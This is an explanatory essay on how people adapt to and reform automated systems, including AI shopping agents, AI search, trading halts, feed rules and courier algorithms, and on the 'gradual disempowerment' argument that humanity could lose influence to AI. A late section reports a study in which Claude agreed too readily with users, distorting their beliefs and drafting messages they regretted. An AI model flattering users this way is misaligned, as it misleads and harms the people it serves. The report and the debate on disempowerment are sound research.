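Sellers have begun to face software that chooses products for shoppers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study how three AI models of that year chose products. Each model was given a page of eight products, such as staplers or toothpastes, and bought one for a typical customer.

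To test how sellers could respond, the researchers gave another copy of GPT-4.1, one of the three models, the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to improve one product's title without inventing any features. They ran 200 purchases with the old title and 200 with the new one, changing nothing else. With the new title, the product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The share did not change significantly in three-quarters of cases, but some products gained more than 20 points.

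One of these was an Aothia mousepad. Its old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned later that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new title moved those features forward and called the pad "large", which shoppers could already infer from the dimensions. Its share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, by about 5 when Claude Sonnet 4 was, and by a statistically insignificant 2 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was.

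The new title may be easier for a person to scan, but it contains almost no new information. Much of Aothia's gain came from rival mousepads that were no worse than before. If their makers rewrote their titles too, some of that gain would probably disappear, but the experiment changed only one title at a time.

The shop's labels and a product's place on the page mattered more than wording. If the shop labelled a product "Overall Pick", a 10 per cent chance of being chosen rose to between 20 and 43 per cent. Place on the page affected the models' choices even when the researchers told them to ignore it. The operator of a shop therefore keeps a great deal of influence when a machine does the shopping.

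What sellers learn about one model may not apply to the next. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row of the page, while the new version favoured the top. One fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although neither its listing nor its competitors' had changed. Sellers would have had to learn the pattern again, as Uber drivers did after the new pay formula.

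### Web pages for AI search

AI search services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity answer questions in a few paragraphs and cite some web pages. Consultants now advise website owners on how to get cited, a practice called generative engine optimisation. They often recommend adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box or code that labels the contents of a page for machines.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested this advice on 158,099 answers to questions about home internet and business software, collected over 90 days in the summer of 2026. In the home-internet data, pages with an FAQ received 18 per cent more citations, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages on the same website. Summary boxes and labelling code also made no significant difference within a website.

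An example with invented numbers shows how the advice could look right even if FAQs had no effect on citations. Suppose a famous website and an obscure one have ten pages each. Every page on the famous site gets 20 citations, and every page on the obscure one gets 5. The famous site has an FAQ on four pages and the obscure one on two. Pages with an FAQ then average 15 citations and the rest about 11. In the real data, FAQs appeared on 43 per cent of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23 per cent of pages from the least-cited quarter.

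Those percentages are some of the best evidence of what website owners do in practice, but they don't show how many owners were writing for AI. FAQs are older than AI search, and owners may have added them for customers or ordinary search engines.

Pages were cited more often than others on the same website when their title and one of their paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. This could also help human readers see quickly whether a page answers their question. But the researchers measured how similar the wording was, not whether the answer was correct, so a page with a wrong answer could match a question just as well as a page with the right one.

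Whether ChatGPT cites a page, even a well-written one, depends on searches that the page's owner can't see. For each question, ChatGPT wrote about four searches of its own, found 26 pages on average and cited three. It wrote new searches each time, so when Chen and Koudas asked the same question twice in a day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15 per cent. Among pages on the same website, how often a page turned up in these searches explained 32 per cent of the variation in citations, while everything the researchers measured about the page itself explained under 3 per cent.

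A company's reputation could also outweigh what it wrote. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the model behind ChatGPT descriptions of internet services with and without brand names. Including the names made Spectrum 33 percentage points less likely to reach the model's top three and Google Fiber 12 points more likely. The experiment used small models, and the larger ones that many people use may behave differently.

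### What human readers gain and lose

Writing for machines can give people more information or make it easier to find. *Reading Is Not Using* cites a 2019 study which found that companies disclosed more detail after a new rule made their reports easier to process. A table that a program can extract is also easier for an investor to copy into a spreadsheet. By contrast, a company that avoids the word "restatement", or an applicant who exaggerates how analytical she is, is only gaming the assessment.

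Word choice may also become a less useful clue for everyone. Cao and colleagues found that negative words on the 2011 list predicted share prices less well after the list was published. This could be partly because companies avoided those words, but such patterns often fade anyway once traders know about them.

People who trade without such software may also pay more. In the 15 minutes after a report came out, the spread widened more for companies with many machine readers. The extra widening was 0.14 per cent of the share price for each standard deviation of expected machine downloads. The researchers attribute this to market makers protecting themselves against investors whose software has already read the report. Reports in a more machine-readable format did not have significantly wider spreads, so the cost seems to come from unequal reading speeds rather than from report formatting.

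Companies now use AI to write reports too. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences in which US companies disclosed risks between 2019 and 2024. Risk disclosures written more heavily with AI were shorter and easier to read, but more repetitive, and they contained less information specific to the company. Share prices reacted less to them, which suggests that investors learned less. Small investors nevertheless traded more after such reports, and they are less likely than professionals to have other sources that would reveal what was missing.

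With AI search, people may never see the original page. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 per cent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited, while 15 per cent of those who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. An answer can also cite a page without drawing much on it, and *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) tries to measure the difference between being cited and being used. A publisher can therefore earn a citation by rewriting a page and still gain very few readers.

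## When have people changed the system and not themselves?

Companies that drop the word "restatement" from reports read by software, and couriers who learn to ride faster, adapt to automated systems without changing them. To change a system, people have usually needed a regulator, a court or a decision by the operator. They have done so in markets, feeds and logistics, but one change took a day and others remain unfinished after years.

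### Trading halts and price bands

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6 per cent, partly because programs meant to protect large investors kept selling as prices dropped. A year later, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which pause all trading after a steep fall. Today a 7 per cent drop in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, pauses trading for 15 minutes. Exchanges can stop matching orders during a crash, when nobody can make hundreds of firms rewrite their selling programs.

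The Flash Crash of 2010 did not trigger these halts, although shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent. Within weeks, regulators began to pause trading in individual shares, and in 2013 they started to replace these pauses with price bands. Backpack Learn, a guide for traders, describes bands of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the share, around a recent reference price. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

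Halts also affect how people trade before a halt begins. An investor who thinks the market will shut after a 7 per cent fall has a reason to sell at 5 per cent, in case she can't sell later. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect". In the model, trading and volatility rise sharply as prices near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's market data support these predictions. In the model a circuit breaker also tends to lower prices overall, according to MIT Sloan, and it can leave investors better or worse off.

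In January 2016, a new rule in China paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days under the rule, and regulators then suspended the rule. Prices were already falling for other reasons, but the thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had to hurry before the market closed.

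US trading halted four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Backpack Learn suggests that the halts prevented a crash like the one in 1987, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them. Price bands have a more obvious benefit, since they block one-cent trades directly. But on 24 August 2015 they produced more than a thousand pauses, which made it hard to price funds that hold many different shares.

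### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Trading halts address crashes but not the speed races that go on all day. Some traders who had worked for large investors and watched prices move away from their orders founded a trading venue called IEX to counter these races. A coil of optical fibre delays every order sent to IEX by 350 microseconds, a delay known as a speed bump. US regulators approved IEX as an exchange in 2016.

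The delay protects orders whose price follows the public market. If a share's price jumps elsewhere, a fast trader may try to buy on IEX at the old price. While the order is in the coil, IEX sees the jump and updates its prices. Winners of the London races were typically ahead by far less than 350 microseconds, so the delay is long enough. But the delay doesn't help a market maker that has posted an offer at a fixed price, because its message to cancel goes through the same coil. The race simply finishes 350 microseconds later. (In 2020 IEX won permission for a type of order that also moves posted offers when its software predicts a price change. The trading firm Citadel Securities sued to stop it and lost.)

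*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a more thorough change. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at a single price. In the earlier example, a market maker was still offering shares at £10.02 after news had made them worth £10.10. With batches, it would nearly always have time to cancel that offer. If it didn't, the firms that wanted its shares would have to outbid one another, and the price would end up near £10.10.

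If each batch lasted 100,000 microseconds, being 10 microseconds faster than a rival would matter only when news came in a particular 10 microseconds of the batch, or one time in 10,000. Budish, Cramton and Shim added in a letter to the US futures regulator that batches would put more orders on offer at each price, making small flash crashes less likely.

Yet *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) found that all 13 US stock exchanges, including IEX, still traded continuously. According to the paper's later version, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024), this is because competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges profit from selling speed, and trading in batches would destroy that business.

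An exchange could turn down a change that would help investors because the change would reduce its own profits over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed. If it switched to trading in batches, it might attract investors from its rivals and earn $300 million in the first year. Its rivals would then copy it, nobody would pay for speed any more, and competition would reduce its profits to almost nothing. Over five years it would earn about $300 million by switching and $500 million by not switching. A new exchange has no speed business to lose, though it also has less to gain if others will soon copy it.

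### Feeds that users can switch off

Governments have mostly let operators decide how to rank feeds and given users a way to avoid the ranking. Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest services to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't use personal data to predict what someone will like. China's rules, which took effect in March 2022, go further on paper. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), they let users switch recommendations off and delete the tags that a service has attached to them. The fine for breaking this rule is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which is trivial for a large platform.

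The option of a chronological feed helps only the people who choose it. About a quarter of the Americans in the X experiment already used the chronological feed, but they were paid volunteers and X had offered the choice for years, so the share elsewhere may be very different. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, people who were given a chronological feed spent less time on the services, which gives operators a reason to make the option inconvenient. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let people keep their choice of feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching back to the one based on profiling.

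Opting out also doesn't change other people's feeds. The Polish party that made its messages more negative to suit Facebook's ranking would have had the same reason to do so if a tenth of its audience had switched the ranking off. Opting out may protect an individual from being steered, but creators will write for the ranked feed as long as most of their audience uses it.

Rules for minors change the default, which matters more because most people never change their settings. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a service shows a child a personalised feed. An industry group challenged the California law in court. China's rules forbid services from using recommendations to lead minors into addiction, but they don't define addiction, so compliance is harder to check than with a ban on personalised feeds. Both kinds of rule depend on the service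 knowing who is a child.

### Warehouse quotas in California

California's warehouse quota law took effect in 2022, after years of reports about injuries and missed breaks at Amazon. Employers must tell workers their quotas in writing, and may not set quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or working safely. Workers can also ask for records of their own speed.

In 2024 the state fined Amazon nearly $6 million for not giving workers written quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, arguing, as it had to the Senate committee, that it had no fixed quotas. The state considered comparing workers with their colleagues to be exactly the practice the law was meant to address. Such a rule depends heavily on how it defines a quota, because a target that moves with the group's speed is harder to write down than a fixed number. The fine punished a failure to disclose, so it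 is not evidence that pickers now work more slowly or get hurt less often.

### Platform work in Europe

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive on 14 October 2024, after nearly three years of negotiation, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), the law will presume that workers are employees of any platform that controls how they work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them and consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers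 will be able to contest significant decisions and have a person review them.

*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reported two days after the deadline that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met it. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. According to Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken workers' existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

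No government had voted against the directive, and only Germany had abstained. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) calls the result a "veto of delay", since a government can hold up a shared decision by doing nothing. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Fines may encourage governments to act, but they don't compensate couriers for the years of delay.

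Courts and regulators have already acted without the directive. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. But each case concerned one company, and most drivers can't spend years in court.

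Platforms may also avoid the directive by having subcontractors employ their couriers, a common arrangement in German food delivery. These couriers already have an employer on paper, so a presumption that they are employees may gain them little from the platform whose software gives them orders. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has called for platforms to employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that banning subcontracted labour would help.

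### Deadlines and fines in China

The day after *Renwu* published its investigation, Meituan promised couriers an extra eight minutes, but this did little to calm the public. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes how state media took up the criticism as the government was starting a campaign against China's biggest technology companies. In July 2021, ten months after the article, seven government departments told platforms to relax their deadlines and not to judge couriers by the "strictest algorithm" (Xinhua, *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers*, 2021). Meanwhile, the police detained couriers who tried to organise strikes.

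The 2022 rules that let users switch off recommendations also cover software that dispatches work. They contain little about how it should treat workers, but they made the platforms describe their algorithms in a public registry. Meituan wrote there that it calculates four delivery times for each order and shows the longest. This is the company's own account, but someone who worked for one of the two main platforms confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

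Fines for lateness lasted much longer. An industry white paper cited by iChongqing put them at 7 to 15 per cent of couriers' monthly income. Meituan began replacing them for one group of couriers in 2022, and in December 2024 it promised to end them for all couriers by the end of 2025 (TechNode, *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties*, 2024). By October 2025 it was testing the change for its other couriers in just over 30 cities (Guo and Wang, *Food delivery platforms to do away with financial penalties, sparking debate*, 2025). The new system had only recently reached the whole country when 甬派 reported on it in late November 2026 (*算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款*, 2026).

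Competition helps explain the delay. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, writes that each platform expected to lose out if it reformed first, so official guidance had little effect. In March 2026 China's official trade union federation and three other bodies issued a procedure for negotiating over algorithms. By 10 November, 18 large companies in delivery, ride-hailing and freight had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. Meituan and its main rival, Taobao Flash (formerly Ele.me), both stopped fining couriers for lateness. A platform that eases the pressure on its couriers is less likely to lose customers if its rivals do the same.

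甬派 reported that in some trial cities, the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8 per cent after the fines ended, and the rate of complaints fell by 12 per cent. One courier said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another, who was usually on time anyway, said the change made little difference to him and he would rather have another five or ten minutes. The figures suggest that the fines did little to make deliveries punctual, but they don't show whether couriers have fewer accidents.

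Both platforms replaced the fines with points. On Taobao Flash, some couriers start with 70 points and gain more for trouble-free deliveries. They lose at most 2 for a late one and earn a bonus if their score is above 75. Meituan can send couriers with low scores for training or stop giving them orders for a time (陆 and 陈 (2026), in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了*). One Meituan courier told Guo and Wang that a low score would still reduce her wages, because the system prioritises people with higher scores when it assigns orders. If a low score cut a courier's orders from 40 to 36 a day, at 5 yuan each, she would lose 20 yuan a day.

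Whether points are gentler than fines therefore depends on how they affect the orders couriers receive, and couriers can't easily see that effect. 许 (2026), in *取消超时扣款折射治理温度*, warns that unclear scoring could keep couriers under pressure. 秦 (2026), in *为平台取消超时罚款叫好*, supports the reform but worries that local delivery stations will keep fining couriers under another name.

### Stopping the clock at red lights

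A change that began in Suzhou in July 2026 deals more directly with dangerous riding. When a courier stops at a red light, the app measures the wait and adds it to her deadline. Meituan used to estimate these waits from old data, but it now combines the courier's location and direction with live data from the traffic authorities, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). By mid-August the system was also running in parts of Beijing and in two other cities, and Meituan expected it to cover more than a million couriers by the end of the year.

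If a courier waits two minutes at a light, she now gets two more minutes to deliver, so running the light no longer helps her meet the deadline. "There is no need to run red lights anymore," a courier in Suzhou said in Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). But couriers still have some reason to run them, because they are paid for each order, and saving two minutes on each of 30 orders leaves an extra hour to deliver more.

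The platforms have also promised more time in bad weather. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) quotes a courier in Tianjin whose usual time limit of 30 minutes rose to about 50 in heavy rain. Xinhua is a state news agency with a reason to present the policy as a success, so its quotes from a few satisfied couriers are weak evidence of how well the policy works nationwide.

### Why some changes came quickly

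Sudden, visible harm brought quick action more reliably than large but scattered harm did. The crashes of 1987 and 2010 each took less than a day, and everyone with shares could see them. The races cost investors far more over a year than on any one trade, and the public has never noticed the losses on any single day. Injuries to couriers were also scattered, and they became a national scandal only after a magazine article about them.

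Small changes happened much faster when the operator was identifiable. Meituan could give its delivery riders eight more minutes overnight, whereas the exchanges took a year to agree on trading halts. But identifying the operator was not enough when a change threatened its income. US stock exchanges are easy to identify, and they have kept continuous trading because they profit from it. Alibaba redesigned its packing instructions without being required to by law, because the new ones saved money. Where an operator would lose by acting alone, a rule or agreement that also binds its rivals can remove much of that loss.

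Data helped people design remedies but was not enough to get them adopted. Britain's regulator had message data showing what the London races cost, but the London exchange kept trading continuously. The red-light system needed live data from the authorities, but platforms had known for years that couriers ran red lights. Lawmakers in California and Europe have tried to give workers more information about how software evaluates them. A picker who knows her quota can show that it leaves no time for a break, but she still needs an inspector or a court to enforce the law.

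Operators adapted most easily when a rule targeted one particular method of control. A platform that gives up fines can deduct points instead, and one that may have to employ its couriers can use a subcontractor. Adding waiting time to deadlines is harder to get around because it gives couriers less reason to run red lights. But a platform could still shorten the basic deadline to offset the extra minutes, so regulators would need to check the total time couriers get.

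## What does the gradual disempowerment argument claim?

People who got an automated system changed often had something that its operator or the government needed. Delivery platforms need couriers, exchanges need investors' orders, and elected politicians need votes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen to that leverage if AI could do nearly everything that people now do for companies and governments. They argue that firms, officials and ordinary users would hand over work and decisions because each gained by it, and that people as a whole could end up with little say.

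### Six claims

The argument is a chain of six claims, some of which are easier to test than others:

1. The economy, culture and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this. This is an empirical claim about the present.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought. This is an empirical claim about causes, which researchers can check against history.
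3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction, though history may offer partial tests.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Researchers can test this now on a small scale, for example in feeds.
5. The three systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. The connections are well documented, but how strongly they would spread this kind of problem is a prediction.
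6. If the systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive. This is a forecast without a precedent.

The third claim matters only if AI replaces most human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to bring this about. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power and doesn't owe it a minimum wage, whereas a person takes years to learn a profession. Expectations could speed up the change. If students expect software to soon do all translation, fewer will train as translators, and employers who can't find one will have another reason to buy the software.

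Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. If a reader accepts the first two claims and thinks each of the other four is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the implied chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well any system, from a computer program to a national economy, gives people what they want. Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment arises without anyone intending it. For example, farmers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she can pay for it, whether or not they care about her. She has money mainly because somebody needs her work.

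Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. This dependence has given governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Ideas spread through people, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

Explicit control often relies on implicit alignment. Strikes and boycotts are deliberate, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. A citizen who loses her job keeps her vote, but it matters only if officials, judges and soldiers respect the election result, and AI could replace many of them too.

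Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment may be the more important of the two, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. The closest examples are partial, such as states that fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may still get richer. Suppose people receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces, and a few decades later they receive 120 of 1,200. They can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent, and most of the economy now serves other purposes, such as building computers for AI systems.

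Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, while entertainment might be almost free. Suppose a household earns 100 units and spends 80 on housing, food and power. If its income doubles while those costs triple, it needs 240 units for them but has only 200.

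Whether relative disempowerment is bad depends on how much it matters that people can steer their society, not just live comfortably in it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a culture made mostly by AI isn't obviously bad in itself, but they would consider losing control of the economy an enormous loss even if living standards held up. Relative disempowerment would become absolute only if AI systems also competed for things people need and governments failed to protect people's access to them.

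People might also recover from either kind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a pension fund that dislikes its trading program can hire another broker, although no single trading firm can end the competition for speed. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose all three.

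### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

The three systems can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both the law and public attitudes.

Using one system to repair another may also move the problem rather than solve it. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can still buy coffee, but they now depend on the government for money, and the government no longer needs their taxes. It would have less to lose by ignoring them, and it could threaten to cut their payments.

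The same kind of incentive also acts on each system separately. AI companies lobby against rules that would reduce their profits, countries compete to develop AI, and some people attached to AI companions try to make such relationships more acceptable.

But many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco. In China, a magazine's report on couriers led to public anger, government pressure and longer deadlines. The connections between systems can therefore spread remedies as well as harm. Kulveit and colleagues don't show that harm would spread faster, and their case depends on remedies becoming weaker as people become less useful.

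### Trading, feeds and logistics in the argument

Kulveit and colleagues mention the older automated systems only briefly. They write that individuals still make most economic choices but have already delegated a small number to software for product recommendation, trading and logistics. They suggest that creators may come to make work mainly for AI audiences, much as they now cater to ranking algorithms. In their account of absolute disempowerment, financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in.

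"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't estimate how many choices people have delegated, and the number varies by field. Programs decide the timing and price of many share trades, but people generally still decide whether a pension fund should own shares.

The comparison with creators is limited because a video maker who wants to rank well still has to hold people's attention. If her audience were AI systems working for other AI systems, she might not have to please any people.

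People can be too slow to compete in a market and still benefit from it and set its rules. They are already much too slow to win the speed races on the London exchange, but someone buying a few hundred shares probably pays less than before trading was automated, and regulators can still require exchanges to halt trading.

### Is disempowerment old or new?

People who take the argument seriously disagree about when disempowerment begins. Some think it began long ago, because trading algorithms and targeted marketing already help turn money into influence, and companies have often been able to resist what most citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Leggett, who argued that corporations already pursue profit in ways that conflict with human flourishing.

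Others think gradual disempowerment begins only when people become redundant. Power looms replaced weavers, but mill owners still needed mechanics, clerks and customers with wages. Kulveit and colleagues lean towards this view when they call AI a unique disruptor, although they also say the danger could grow out of current trends.

If disempowerment is an old trend, supporters of the argument can say that the process is already visible, while sceptics can say that power has always been unequal and AI isn't the main cause. Many of the older cases involve people losing influence to other people. When a fast trading firm profits from a pension fund's order, the firm's human owners gain. If most citizens want to close a data centre and the law protects its owner, one group of people prevails over another. This can be a serious injustice, but the sixth claim is that humans as a whole lose influence.

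If disempowerment is an old trend, people's influence should decline steadily as automation spreads. If it begins when people become redundant, they may lose little influence for years and then lose much of it quickly. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe. Amazon's warehouses use many robots but are still far from running without workers.

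### What the labour share measures

The labour share is the part of a country's income that people receive for their work. Kulveit and colleagues write that it has stayed at around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. They take this as evidence that people still do most of the economy's work and that the economy mostly serves their wants.

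The 60 per cent figure comes from a database run by the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. The database begins in 1950, so it can't show a century of stability by itself. The figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Official US figures for employees' pay and benefits leave this out and come to around half of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing the country's goods and services.

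Suppose that out of every 100 units of income, employees earn 52 and self-employed people earn 8 from their work. The labour share is 60 per cent if it includes the self-employed and 52 per cent if it counts only employees. Someone who compared this year's figure for employees' pay with the 60 per cent in *Gradual Disempowerment* would see a large fall even if neither measure had changed.

Even a real fall in labour's share of the economy wouldn't prove that AI had taken influence away from people, because the money might go to human shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share separately from those of labour and capital. They also want to track how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

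### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Some recent evidence concerns individuals rather than whole societies. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly looked for conversations that could have these effects. In some, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its answers word for word. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another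 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

The most common severe risk was that Claude would distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This risk usually arose because Claude agreed too readily with the user, and seldom because Claude invented facts. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

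The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions against a user's values in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases are rare, so even a small error rate could distort their count. If the model had wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would have produced a rate above 0.076 per cent. In tests, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model could meet that standard while often confusing "moderate" with "severe". The counts of actual harm may be too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

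Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, and the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted against their values. Approval, like clicks on a feed, is weak evidence that a system is good for its users.

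The study doesn't measure people's influence over an economy or a state, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection. They think workers will probably have to compete with people who use AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If the AI users win because they are faster, but their work reflects their own values less well, the economy could start to drift while people still have jobs.

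### Resistance and conflict

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. People have often organised against the effects of new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks that skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may organise better than earlier workers did. People whose jobs depend on AI companies may defend the technology, which could lead to open conflict. The outcome could also vary by region, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions.

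A forecast of disempowerment could also turn out to be wrong because people acted on it, just as a school that learns which pupils may drop out can help them stay. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the case where people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development.

Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance. They argue that companies and countries that hold back on AI will lose to those that don't, and that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. They also propose remedies, such as taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster and more representative. Their account therefore leaves people more room to act than Jedlička suggests. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt.

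Much therefore depends on how quickly resistance succeeds. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. In China, Meituan was still fining some couriers for lateness five years after the magazine's investigation. If resistance to AI took that long, people could lose much of their bargaining power before it succeeded.

### Living off capital

Some people hope that humans will keep their influence by owning the companies that use AI. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay, Millidge accepts that AI could do the work while humanity lives off its investments. But according to Kulveit and colleagues, the essay argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology is advancing quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud,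 who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the same point in an interview with Wilbin and added that kings who had once owned everything ended up as figureheads.

Suppose landowners have 100 units of wealth that grow by 1 per cent a year, and factory owners have 10 units that grow by 8 per cent. After 50 years the landowners have about 164 and the factory owners about 469. The landowners are richer than before, but their share of the total has fallen from 91 to 26 per cent.

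However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich. A modern investor can also buy shares in the whole stock market, including publicly traded AI companies, so her wealth might keep up with economic growth better than wealth held in farmland did. But many people own few or no shares, and ownership is only as secure as the courts and governments that enforce it. If those institutions no longer depended on people, they would have less reason to protect people's property.

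### Help from aligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose power even if every AI system did what its user wanted. This is their reply to the objection that people could ask such systems which policies would leave them powerless, and then avoid those policies. For example, one company's AI might replace staff to raise profits, as instructed, and its rivals' AI systems might do the same, until few people earned enough to buy what the companies sold.

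In the 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares some responses to the argument to a shell game, in which a trickster keeps moving a pea between cups. When asked how people will earn a living, someone may answer that the state will support them, but this moves the hard part of the problem to keeping the state responsive. Leaving the problem to future AI can move the hard part again, because people would still need the power to act on the AI's advice.

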